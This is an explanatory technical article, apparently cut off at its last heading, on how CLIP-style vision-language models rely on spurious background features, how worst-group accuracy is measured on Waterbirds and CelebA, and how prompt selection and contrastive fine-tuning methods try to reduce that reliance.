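# Suppressing spurious features in pretrained vision-language models for worst-group robustness

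## Spurious features, groups and worst-group accuracy

Vision-language models are neural networks that relate images to text. The best known, CLIP, can sort photographs into classes that a user names in words. It also makes a characteristic mistake. If a picture shows a gull, which is a waterbird, in front of trees instead of sea, CLIP often picks "landbird" when given the choice between "landbird" and "waterbird". Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* that a large CLIP model classified only 33.96% of such images correctly.

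The trees are a spurious feature (or spurious attribute), something in the image that correlates with the class in the data but is not part of the class. The gull's shape and plumage are its core feature, which makes it a waterbird on any background. All images that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute form a group, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. The gull among the trees belongs to the waterbirds on land, which are a minority group, meaning one that is rare in training because its spurious attribute seldom occurs with its class. A model that relies on the background does well on the common groups and badly on the rare ones, but its errors on the rare ones barely lower its average accuracy.

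### How CLIP ties a bird to its background

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together, from scratch, on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and both kinds of embedding lie in the same space. The training objective is a contrastive loss, which pulls chosen pairs of embeddings together and pushes other pairs apart. Write *u*ᵢ for the embedding of image *i* and *v*ᵢ for the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length one. For a batch of *N* pairs the loss is

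$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]
$$

The first term compares an image's own caption with every other caption in the batch, and the second compares a caption's own image with every other image. Training used very large batches of 32,768 pairs. The temperature τ, which is learned during training, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100, at which point a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.02 higher than another's is about seven times as probable.

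Zero-shot classification reuses this machinery with no training on the task. The user writes a text prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a waterbird.", and the image gets the class whose prompt has the most similar embedding. With two classes, everything depends on the sign of *u* · (*v*_waterbird − *v*_landbird). Whatever in the picture moves *u* along that difference moves the decision, and it makes no difference to the formula whether that is a bill or a pond. (The text encoder takes any text at all, so one can also embed a spurious description, a text that names what the model should ignore, such as "in the mountains". Several of the training methods depend on this.)

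The loss does not distinguish the bird from its surroundings. Some captions mention the habitat, so the bird and the lake appear together in both the image and the text. Other captions omit the habitat even though the image shows it. In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how the text embedding of "a photo of a landbird" drifts towards land when many photographs with that caption also contain land. A forest background helps the model pick the right caption out of 32,768, so using it lowers the loss.

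CLIP appears to pick up this kind of co-occurrence from its captions. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) used LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs, to measure how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict. Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 synthetic images, each showing an object to classify next to a second thing. Zero-shot accuracy rose with the co-occurrence score (*r* = 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. This gap was only slightly smaller in the largest model (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8). An image generator may draw rare pairs less well, which would inflate the effect. But when Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, they still found a correlation of 0.75 and a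 gap of 10 points.

How strong the tie becomes depends on what the captions contain. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, analysed a simplified CLIP with linear encoders, in which the similarity of an image and a text is approximately

$$
s(\text{image},\text{text}) \approx \sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}\,a_i\,b_j
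$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* in the image, *b*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* in the text, and *C*ᵢⱼ is their covariance over the training pairs. If forests in the photographs tend to appear with "landbird" in the captions, the corresponding *C*ᵢⱼ is positive, and a forest in any image raises that image's score for "landbird".

Their simplest case has two features, and it is easy to put into terms of birds. Let the core feature scatter around +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds with variance σ². Let the background be close to +1 for water and −1 for land, and let it match the class with probability *p*. Working out the covariances gives the "waterbird" prompt a score of

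$$
(1+\sigma^2)\cdot\text{core} + (2p-1)\cdot\text{background}
$$

With σ² = 1 and *p* = 0.95, the weights are 2 for the bird and 0.9 for the background. The background therefore still affects the classification, and about 29% of waterbirds on land are misclassified as landbirds, compared with 7% of waterbirds on water. The bird's weight includes the extra σ² because the captions describe the individual bird. If each caption held only the class name, the weights would be 1 and 0.9, and the error on waterbirds on land would rise to about 46%. This fits the result of Xue and colleagues that captions that only give the label bring no gain in robustness, while rich captions make contrastive training more robust than ordinary supervised training. Because this model has only two features and a linear encoder, I would rely only on the direction of these differences, not their size.

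GradCAM draws a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a model's output. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) applied it layer by layer to a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder (a convolutional network) and found that the last layer concentrates on a very small part of the image, often the background rather than the bird.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

To measure the problem, researchers need images whose backgrounds they control. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made such a dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which supplies a pixel-level outline of each bird, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds (such as gulls, puffins and pelicans) and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird.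 Water backgrounds show an ocean or natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of each class in the training set on the background that fits it and 5% on the other. This gives 4,795 training images, with 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. They split each class in the test set evenly between the two backgrounds because the rare groups would otherwise be too small for measuring accuracy. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 2,255 test images for each landbird group and 642 for each waterbird group.

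The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate, has the same even split. This helps any method under test because, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, a validation set as skewed as the training set would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. In an ordinary application, the validation set would be skewed. Another limitation of Waterbirds is that its images are pasted together. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) notes that UrbanCars, a later benchmark with two spurious cues per image, also consists of cut-outs.

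CelebA, the other standard dataset, consists of real photographs of celebrities' faces. The class is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious attribute is gender. The 162,770 training images comprise 71,629 of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. Blond men are the only minority group. A model that never trained on a dataset may not have learned its correlations. Yang and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy does not drop for blond men, so they left CelebA out of their experiments.

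### Two ways to score a classifier

Let acc_g be the share of test images in group *g* that a model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model classifies worst:

$$
\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g
$$

Adjusted average accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies on the test set, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set. With *n*_g training images in group *g* and *n* in total,

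$$
\text{Adjusted average} = \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g
$$

The weights correct for the even split of the test set, so the weighted average estimates the model's accuracy on new data with the same mixture of groups as the training data. The table applies both formulas to a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background and to zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The group accuracies for CLIP are those that Yang and colleagues measured.

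| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Background only | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 72.95% | 100% | 93.44% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.84% | 0% | 44.92% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.17% | 0% | 59.03% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.04% | 100% | 91.59% |
| **Adjusted average** | | | **95.0%** | **90.8%** |
| **Worst group** | | | **0%** | **44.9%** |

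For CLIP, the four weighted terms are 68.2, 1.7, 0.7 and 20.2, which add up to 90.8. A classifier that uses only the background therefore beats CLIP by four points on the adjusted average. In an unweighted count over the test images, that classifier would score exactly 50% and CLIP about 70.5%, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the average a paper reports.

The worst group is not always the smallest one. This CLIP model does worst on landbirds on water, although the training set has more than three times as many of them as waterbirds on land, the smallest group. The model had seen none of these training images, so their counts cannot explain its errors. CLIP's worst-group score also varies, with published figures for models not trained on Waterbirds ranging from 27.5% in Ye and colleagues to 70.1% in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022).

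The weights also explain why methods that help the worst group often lose a little average accuracy. Suppose a method raises accuracy on landbirds on water by 40 points and lowers it on landbirds on land by 3. The first change adds 1.5 points to the adjusted average, and the second subtracts 2.2.

Worst-group accuracy is measured on few images, so small differences between methods can easily be noise. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for a group of 642 images and nearly 4 for the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model relied on the background, so a low score does not prove that the background caused the errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) shows CLIP correctly recognizing a water ouzel by the water around it, and mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah even though CLIP's heat map lies on the animal.

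### Training for the average and training for the worst group

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all training examples. Sorting that average by group gives

$$
\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i) = \arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)
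$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and *L*_g the mean loss in group *g*. The 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.17% of the weight. A change that raises their mean loss pays for itself if it lowers the mean loss on landbirds on land by about a sixtieth as much. Learning the background is a change of that sort: it settles 95% of the training images at once, and the remaining 5% cost little.

The small weight is only part of the explanation, because a large network can fit the exceptions too. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (an ordinary image classifier with no text encoder) by ERM until it converged, it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the 56. Its worst-group accuracy on the test set was 60.0%, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

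Group DRO (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average with a maximum:

$$
\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)
$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the network on each example in proportion to its group's weight. Waterbirds on land can therefore have a large influence on training when their loss is high, even though there are few of them.

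Sagawa and colleagues found that this does surprisingly little by itself. If the network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in all groups, and the maximum is as small as the average. On CelebA, Group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% on the worst group. The remedy was regularization strong enough to keep the network from fitting everything, either through a heavy penalty on large parameters or by stopping the training early. Under the heavy penalty ERM gave up the minority images even in training and fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds' worst test group, while Group DRO reached 84.6%. With all settings tuned, the scores on Waterbirds were these:

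| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sampling every group equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Equal sampling is far simpler and achieves most of the gain. But both methods need a group label on every training image, so someone must identify the spurious attribute in advance and annotate it. Somewhat inaccurate labels can still help. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, and Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the original worst group, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

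All these figures come from training an entire network, which takes a lot of compute for a model of CLIP's size. Two options need less compute because they freeze the encoders and train only a small model on the embeddings. A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns one weight vector per class from the embeddings of labelled images. These vectors replace the text prompts. An adapter is a small network, usually two layers with a narrow middle, that transforms each image embedding before the comparison with the class prompts, which stay unchanged.

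Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, used ERM to train a linear probe and an adapter on CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings. In their set-up, zero-shot CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 36.6% on Waterbirds. The adapter raised this to 60.8%, while the linear probe lowered it to 7.9%, although the probe's average accuracy of 93.5% was higher than zero-shot CLIP's. On CelebA, both lowered worst-group accuracy, from 74.0% zero-shot to 36.1% with the adapter and 11.9% with the probe.

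## How CLIP scores on Waterbirds before any training

Zhang and Ré started from 36.6%, one of several published scores for CLIP on Waterbirds without training. Yang and colleagues measured 44.9% for a CLIP model with the same ResNet-50 image encoder. With a different encoder, ViT-B/16, published scores range from about 26% to 70%. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches. The number is the patch width in pixels, and B and L mark the base and large sizes. The reported gain from a training method depends on which of these scores is used as the starting point.

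### The published scores side by side

Many of the scores come from different text prompts. Zhang and Ré put each class name into a single sentence. Ye and colleagues did the same for their baseline, using a sentence such as "a photo of a landbird". Yang and colleagues used the 80 templates (sentences with a gap for the class name) that OpenAI released with CLIP. Ye and colleagues also tried all 80 together.

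Two more scores come from papers with other aims. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured 25.9% in *StarFT*, presumably with ViT-B/16, before applying their fine-tuning method. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues measured 70.1% for OpenAI's CLIP in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, apparently also with ViT-B/16, the encoder they use for CLIP elsewhere. The table gives worst-group accuracy without any training on Waterbirds.

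| Image encoder | One prompt, Zhang and Ré | One prompt, Ye and colleagues | 80 templates, Ye and colleagues | 80 templates, Yang and colleagues | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 44.9% | |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.0% | 27.5% | 23.5% | | |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.0% | | | | 25.9% (Kim and colleagues), 70.1% (Ranasinghe and colleagues) |
| ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 27.6% | 33.3% | 34.0% (336-pixel images) | |

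For ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14, the 80 templates account for most of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues report scores 8.3 points higher than Zhang and Ré on both encoders. When Ye and colleagues went from one prompt to all 80 and changed nothing else, their score rose by 7.4 points on ResNet-50 and 5.7 on ViT-L/14, but fell by 4 points on ViT-B/32. The 19.5-point gap between the two one-prompt scores for ViT-B/32 remains unexplained, unless small differences in the prompt's wording can produce a gap that large.

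The choice of test images is unlikely to explain the differences in scores. Ranasinghe and colleagues tested on 5,794 images, the exact total of the four groups in the standard test set, and Yang and colleagues took their copy from WILDS, a public library of benchmarks. Zero-shot classification also involves no randomness, so the same weights, images and prompts should give the same score every time. Even the 3.5-point gap between the two 80-template scores for ResNet-50 must therefore come from some difference in procedure, such as the spelling of the class names or the resizing of the images.

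Combining the templates differently could also cause this. Ye and colleagues average the 80 similarities, but one can instead average the 80 text embeddings and rescale the result to length one. If the averaged embedding has length 0.90 for "landbird" and 0.91 for "waterbird", rescaling at a similarity of 0.25 favours "landbird" by 0.003, which is enough to change the prediction for an image whose two similarities almost tie.

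The 25.9% is harder to explain. According to the extended version of *StarFT*, the prompt was "This is a picture of a [class]." and followed Zhang and Ré, who report 34.0% for ViT-B/16. The weights may differ, because Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on private data, but describe their checkpoint as trained on the public LAION data. Their Waterbirds table also does not name the encoder, and its scores of 25.9% on the worst group and 87.1% on average nearly match the 25.7% and 87.3% that Zhang and Ré report for the larger ViT-L/14. But on CIFAR-10.02, a benchmark that mixes two sources of small photographs, Kim and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.0%, while Zhang and Ré report 72.0% with ViT-L/14, so the larger encoder is not a satisfying explanation.

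### Why the worst group changes with the encoder

The same worst-group score can result from quite different errors. The first two columns below are from Yang and colleagues, and the third from Ranasinghe and colleagues.

| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | OpenAI's CLIP, three-way task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Landbirds on water | **44.9%** | 90.2% | 90.5% |
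| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | **34.0%** | **70.1%** |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% | 88.3% |

ResNet-50 does worst on landbirds on water, and ViT-L/14 does worst on waterbirds on land. The ViT misclassifies 44% of waterbirds as landbirds even on water, where the background should help, so it is biased towards predicting "landbird" on either background. A mismatched background lowers its accuracy by 9 points for landbirds and 22 for waterbirds, compared with 49 and 33 for ResNet-50. So the ViT has the lower worst-group score even though the background affects it less.

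The arithmetic of zero-shot classification allows for such a lean. Let *d* = *v*_waterbird − *v*_landbird be the difference between the two prompt embeddings, and split each image embedding *u*ᵢ into the mean *m* of all the image embeddings and a remainder *r*ᵢ. The score that decides the class is then

$$
u_i\cdot d = m\cdot d + r_i\cdot d
$$

The first term is the same for every image. If the "landbird" prompt fits bird pictures in general slightly better, *m* · *d* is negative and every image shifts towards "landbird". The second term captures the differences between images, including the bird and the background. Rewording the prompts changes *d*, and therefore both terms.

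A rough calculation shows how much the first term could matter. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the average score for waterbirds on land is 0.41 standard deviations on the wrong side of the threshold (34.0% accuracy), and the average for landbirds on water is 1.29 on the right side (90.2%). Moving the threshold by 0.85 standard deviations would put both averages 0.44 on the right side, giving each group an accuracy of about 67%. The best threshold for ResNet-50 would give only about 52%. Under this crude assumption, moving the thresholds would reverse the order of the two encoders without changing either network.

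This also helps explain the 70.1%. Ranasinghe and colleagues' scores on landbirds are within half a point of Yang and colleagues' scores for ViT-L/14, but their scores on waterbirds are 33 points higher on water backgrounds and 36 points higher on land. Scores fall by similar amounts in the two columns when the background doesn't match the bird, so Ranasinghe and colleagues' much better worst-group score is weak evidence that their CLIP model relies less on the background. The score is better mostly because the model recognizes more waterbirds on either background.

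Why it recognizes them is less clear. Ranasinghe and colleagues gave the model three classes instead of two, but if the other two prompts stay the same, adding a third cannot raise the score, because it can only turn right answers into wrong ones. Their procedure also doesn't produce high scores for every model. A CLIP model that they trained themselves, with the same type of encoder but less data, got 38.8% on landbirds on water, its worst group. The most likely remaining cause is the wording of the classes.

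### How far wording alone moves the score

Zhang and Ré tested prompts that name the background as well as the bird, such as "a waterbird on a land background", so that an image can match a prompt for its background without matching the wrong bird. These prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 55.9% with ResNet-50, but lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 87.8%. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. Writing such prompts also requires knowing the spurious attribute.

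SAGE, the method of Ye and colleagues, needs neither that knowledge nor any training. It chooses a template separately for each image. For template *j*, let *v*ᵢʲ be the embedding of the prompt for class *i*. The separation score of the template on an image with embedding *u* is the difference between its highest and its lowest class similarity:

$$
\sigma_j(u)=\max_i \cos(u,v_i^{\,j})-\min_i \cos(u,v_i^{\,j})
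$$

SAGE computes this for all 80 templates, keeps the *K* templates with the largest scores and classifies the image by their average similarities. The default is *K* = 1, so a single template decides. Here is an example with invented similarities for a gull in front of trees:

| Template | "landbird" | "waterbird" | Separation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a ..." | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.004 | landbird |
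| "a drawing of a ..." | 0.228 | 0.241 | 0.013 | waterbird |
| "a blurry photo of a ..." | 0.249 | 0.247 | 0.002 | landbird |

The second template has the largest separation, so SAGE correctly predicts "waterbird", although two of the three templates score "landbird" higher. But the separation doesn't depend on which class scores higher. If the third template had given 0.265 for "landbird" and 0.245 for "waterbird", its separation of 0.020 would have been the largest and SAGE's prediction would have been wrong.

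Ye and colleagues argue that a prompt affected by the background leaves the two classes close together, while a less affected one separates them. Their own theorem sits badly with this. To prove that a biased model chooses the wrong class, they take the probability of the right class to be near zero, which means a wide separation in the wrong direction. The better support is empirical. On CelebA, templates with higher separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on all five models they tested. They do not report the same check for Waterbirds, where the worst-group accuracies were as follows (ALIGN and AltCLIP are two other models that match images to text):

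| Model | One standard prompt | Random template | All 80 templates | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 34.2% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| ALIGN | 50.0% | 46.6% | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| AltCLIP | 37.2% | 34.1% | 29.6% | 42.6% |
| **Mean** | **36.7%** | **40.1%** | **36.2%** | **44.9%** |

For ViT-B/32, changing only the template moves the score from 23.5% to 46.0%. SAGE gains 8.2 points on average over the standard prompt, but a template picked at random already gains 3.4, so the selection rule accounts for less than 5 points of the improvement. On ResNet-50, SAGE scores 4.5 points lower than a random template. On ALIGN, the standard prompt is best.

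Ye and colleagues also ran two methods that use information about the spurious attribute. RoboShot uses a language model to identify the attribute, and TIE* uses prompts that describe it to estimate and remove its influence on each image embedding. Neither these methods nor SAGE is reliably best across models. On Waterbirds, RoboShot averaged 41.5% and TIE* averaged 38.4%, both below SAGE, but TIE* reached 55.8% on ViT-B/32 and RoboShot reached 54.2% on AltCLIP, each about 10 points above SAGE on the same model.

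### Choosing a model with group labels

Training adds another source of difference. A training run produces many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and researchers must choose which checkpoint and which training settings to use. They can choose by average accuracy or by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires a group label on every validation image, even if training used none.

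Zhang and Ré state that they use no group labels in training but assume them in the validation data, both for tuning the settings and for choosing the model. Yang and colleagues likewise stop training at the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They do this for every trained model in their Waterbirds comparison, including ordinary ERM, so the methods in that table have the same advantage. They also recommend one version of their loss for images without attribute labels, but its reported score still depends on such labels because they used them to decide when to stop training.

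The help can be large because the rare groups contribute so little to average accuracy. On data with the training set's group proportions, selecting by average accuracy would rule out a checkpoint that gained 40 points on waterbirds on land if it lost just 0.7 points on landbirds on land. The evenly split validation set of Waterbirds makes this mistake less likely. If its proportions match the test set's, the 40-point gain adds 4.4 points to average validation accuracy.

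To measure how much the validation group labels help, one would have to select a checkpoint from the same set twice, once with the labels and once without.

Kim and colleagues followed a stricter protocol. They fine-tuned on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, and used Waterbirds only for testing, so no Waterbirds label influenced the model they kept. SAGE has no checkpoints to choose between, but it has a setting, *K*. Ye and colleagues chose *K* = 1 after comparing worst-group accuracies for five values on Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the benchmarks they report results on. On ResNet-50, *K* = 5 did better. Group labels therefore influenced the default value of *K*, although users don't need group labels to apply it.

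### What to ask before comparing two scores

- **Which model is it?** "CLIP" is not a sufficient answer. The encoder, the source of the weights and the image resolution should all match.
- **What were the prompts, and did anyone try to improve them for the baseline?** A method that lifts ViT-L/14 from 25.7% to 45% has made a large gain over one fixed sentence, but Ye and colleagues reached 47.8% by choosing among templates.
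- **What are the accuracies of all four groups?** Training can raise the worst group by moving the threshold between the classes while the model goes on using the background. In that case waterbirds gain on both backgrounds and landbirds lose on both, or the reverse. A smaller gap between backgrounds within each class is better evidence, provided that the accuracies are not all close to 100%.
- **Which labels decided when to stop and which settings to keep?** If one method used validation group labels and the other did not, part of the difference may come from the selection.

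## Contrastive fine-tuning with a described spurious attribute

Unlike prompt selection, the method that Yang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2023 changes some of CLIP's weights. It first searches for attributes that CLIP relies on, and a person decides which of these are spurious. Fine-tuning with extra losses then separates the chosen attribute from the class. The training can use a text description of the attribute, in which case nobody has to label individual images for it.

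### Finding the attribute

The makers of Waterbirds chose its spurious attribute themselves, so there is nothing to find. For other datasets, Yang and colleagues use OWL-ViT, an object detector that looks for whatever objects the user names in words. They gave it the object names from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and left out names that were also classes in the fine-tuning data. For each class and each detected attribute *s*, they then computed an accuracy gap:

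$$
\delta(s) = \text{acc}(\text{images with } s) - \text{acc}(\text{images without } s)
$$

They kept the five attributes with the largest gaps in each class and ranked these across all classes. An attribute can have a large gap without being spurious. For example, a model may recognize yellow taxis more easily than others, but yellow is arguably part of what a taxi looks like in many cities. A person therefore reviews the top of the list and decides which attributes are spurious, using GradCAM heat maps if necessary. This takes much less work than annotating every image.

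Yang and colleagues ran the search on ImageNet with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and list five of the correlations they found:

| Class | Accuracy gap (points) | Spurious attribute | Class CLIP confuses it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | 62.1 | baby | water bottle |
| Can opener | 45.2 | can | letter opener |
| Eraser | 18.5 | hand | pencil case |
| Whistle | 15.2 | ring | padlock |
| Pencil sharpener | 8.4 | pencil | pencil case |

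The paper has three different figures for the drop in accuracy on pacifiers. The 62.1 points in this list should refer to training images, because Yang and colleagues ran the detection on those (ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class). Their description of the datasets has 69.1 points for what looks like the same measurement. The two numbers differ in a single digit, so one may be a misprint. The third figure, 69.2 points, comes from the validation set, where accuracy on the worst group was 30.8%. This implies that CLIP recognized every pacifier that appeared with a baby.

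None of these gaps proves that the baby itself is the cause, because photographs without a baby may also show the pacifier in its packaging or from an odd angle. Yang and colleagues also point out that an object detector misses lighting, blur and camera angle, and they suggest adding such properties to the data separately.

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RaVL*, tested the ranking on models they had fine-tuned on data with a planted correlation, such as a red rectangle that often appears with one handwritten digit, or one everyday object that often appears with another. Each detection method then ranked regions of the test images by how likely they were to show the planted feature. Across all 654 models, the feature appeared in 20.0% of the accuracy-gap method's top ten regions, compared with 21.2% for a random order. Among the 168 models whose accuracy shifted by more than 40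 points with the planted feature, the figures were 42.0% for the method and 12.5% for the random order. The pacifier, with a gap above 60 points, resembles these easier cases, but the pencil sharpener does not.

A plain gap also ignores how many images it rests on. Suppose a class has 50 images, and an attribute appears in just two of them, both of which the model gets right, while it gets half of the other 48 right. The gap is 50 points, on the strength of two images. A second attribute appears in 20 images, with 90% accuracy where it is present and 50% where it is absent. Its gap is only 40 points, although the evidence for it is far better. Varma and colleagues multiply each gap by a weight,

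$$
w = \frac{2\min(n_{\text{with}},\,n_{\text{without}})}{n_{\text{with}}+n_{\text{without}}}
$$

which turns the two gaps into 4 and 32 points. In their tests on 171 models fine-tuned on photographs, the weight raised the share of correct regions from 21.2% to 40.9%. Anyone who uses the detection step of Yang and colleagues could add it at no cost.

### The four losses

Once someone has picked an attribute, training begins. All the new losses have the same form. Take an example *i* with embedding *a*ᵢ, a set *P* of positives, which should end up near it, and a set *N* of negatives, which should end up far away. With *b* for the embeddings of the other examples, the shared term is

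$$
\text{CS} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{p\in P}\left[\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot b_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'\in P}e^{a_i\cdot b_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_{q\in N}e^{a_i\cdot b_q/\tau}}\right]
$$

Suppose one positive has similarity 0.6, one negative has similarity 0.7, and the temperature τ is 0.1. The fraction is *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + *e*⁷) = 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If the two similarities are swapped, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. A small increase in the positive similarity lowers the loss by 7.3 times that increase in the first case but only 2.7 times in the second, so pairs in which the negative has the higher similarity influence training the most.

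CLIP's loss uses one positive for each image, its caption. Here every suitable example in the batch is a positive, and because all the positives appear in the denominator, the loss cannot reach zero when there are several. With ten positives, its minimum is log 10, or about 2.3.

Yang and colleagues use this loss term four times. Two of the losses concern the class and two concern the spurious attribute. Each pair has one loss for image embeddings and one for text embeddings.

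| Loss | Embeddings | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*_vc | images | same class | other class |
| *L*_lc | texts | same class, different template | other class |
| *L*_vs | images | same spurious attribute | different attribute, or none |
| *L*_ls | texts | same spurious attribute | different attribute, or none |

The full objective is the plain sum of these and the original CLIP loss:

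$$
L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \underbrace{L_{vc} + L_{vs}}_{\text{images}} + \underbrace{L_{lc} + L_{ls}}_{\text{texts}}
$$

In their main experiments, however, Yang and colleagues include only one of the two spurious losses. The version with *L*_vs (below, the image version) needs an attribute label on every training image, just as Group DRO does. The version with *L*_ls (the language version) does not, since the attribute is in the text. They build the language losses from templates but do not print the wording that includes the attribute. That wording would have to be something like "a photo of a waterbird on land" for the loss to have anything to separate.

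A loss on texts alone can change how CLIP classifies images because zero-shot classification depends on the difference between the two class prompts, and training the text side changes that difference. If the texts for waterbirds on land move away from those for landbirds on land, the plain "waterbird" and "landbird" prompts move too, because they pass through the same weights. This can only help if CLIP already connects the words for the attribute with its appearance. Yang and colleagues say this is probably true of babies, water and land, but they recommend the image version for rarer or more specialized attributes.

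### Which images belong together

The formula for *L*_vs doesn't match the example that accompanies it. In the formula, the positives are all images in the batch with the same spurious attribute as image *i*, whatever their class. In the example, the loss pulls waterbirds on water together and pushes them away from waterbirds on land and from landbirds on either background, so the positives share both class and attribute.

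For the earlier example of the gull in front of trees, the table shows how each loss affects the image's similarity to the others in its batch.

| Other image | *L*_vc | *L*_vs, grouped by attribute | *L*_vs, grouped by class and attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | pull | pull | pull |
| Waterbird on water | pull | push | push |
| Landbird on land | push | **pull** | **push** |
| Landbird on water | push | push | push |

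The two versions differ only in the third row. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 3,498 are landbirds. Under the formula as written, about 98% of the gull's positives would therefore be landbirds, and the loss would teach the model the confusion that the method is supposed to correct. *L*_vc would then have to reverse this effect. Grouping by both class and attribute avoids the problem.

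Even the better version keeps background information in the image embedding. It pushes waterbirds on land away from waterbirds on water, which is only possible if the embedding encodes the background. It discourages mixing landbirds on water with waterbirds on water. The method aims to separate the background from the class, which is a weaker goal than removing the background.

The paper's text is consistent with both groupings, so only the training code can show which one produced the published numbers. Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula alone might use the worse grouping.

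### What the training can change

Yang and colleagues freeze both encoders and train only the projection layers, which map the encoders' outputs into the shared embedding space. In preliminary experiments this gave better average and worst-group accuracy on every dataset they studied.

However, "projection layer" refers to different things in the two models. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Wilson and Lei, 2024) reports 14,789,632 trained parameters for ResNet-50 and 786,432 for ViT-L/14. The first number is exactly the size of the attention-pooling layer at the end of CLIP's ResNet-50. This layer weights the positions of the last feature map and merges them into one vector, so training it can change which parts of the image count. The second is the size of a single 1,024 by 768 matrix, so training in the ViT can only recombine 1,024 numbers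 that the frozen encoder has already computed.

Neither count includes weights on the text side. The language losses use no images, so if the text projection stayed fixed, they would have no projection weights to train. But adding a language loss changes the scores Yang and colleagues report, so the counts are probably incomplete.

### Accuracy on Waterbirds

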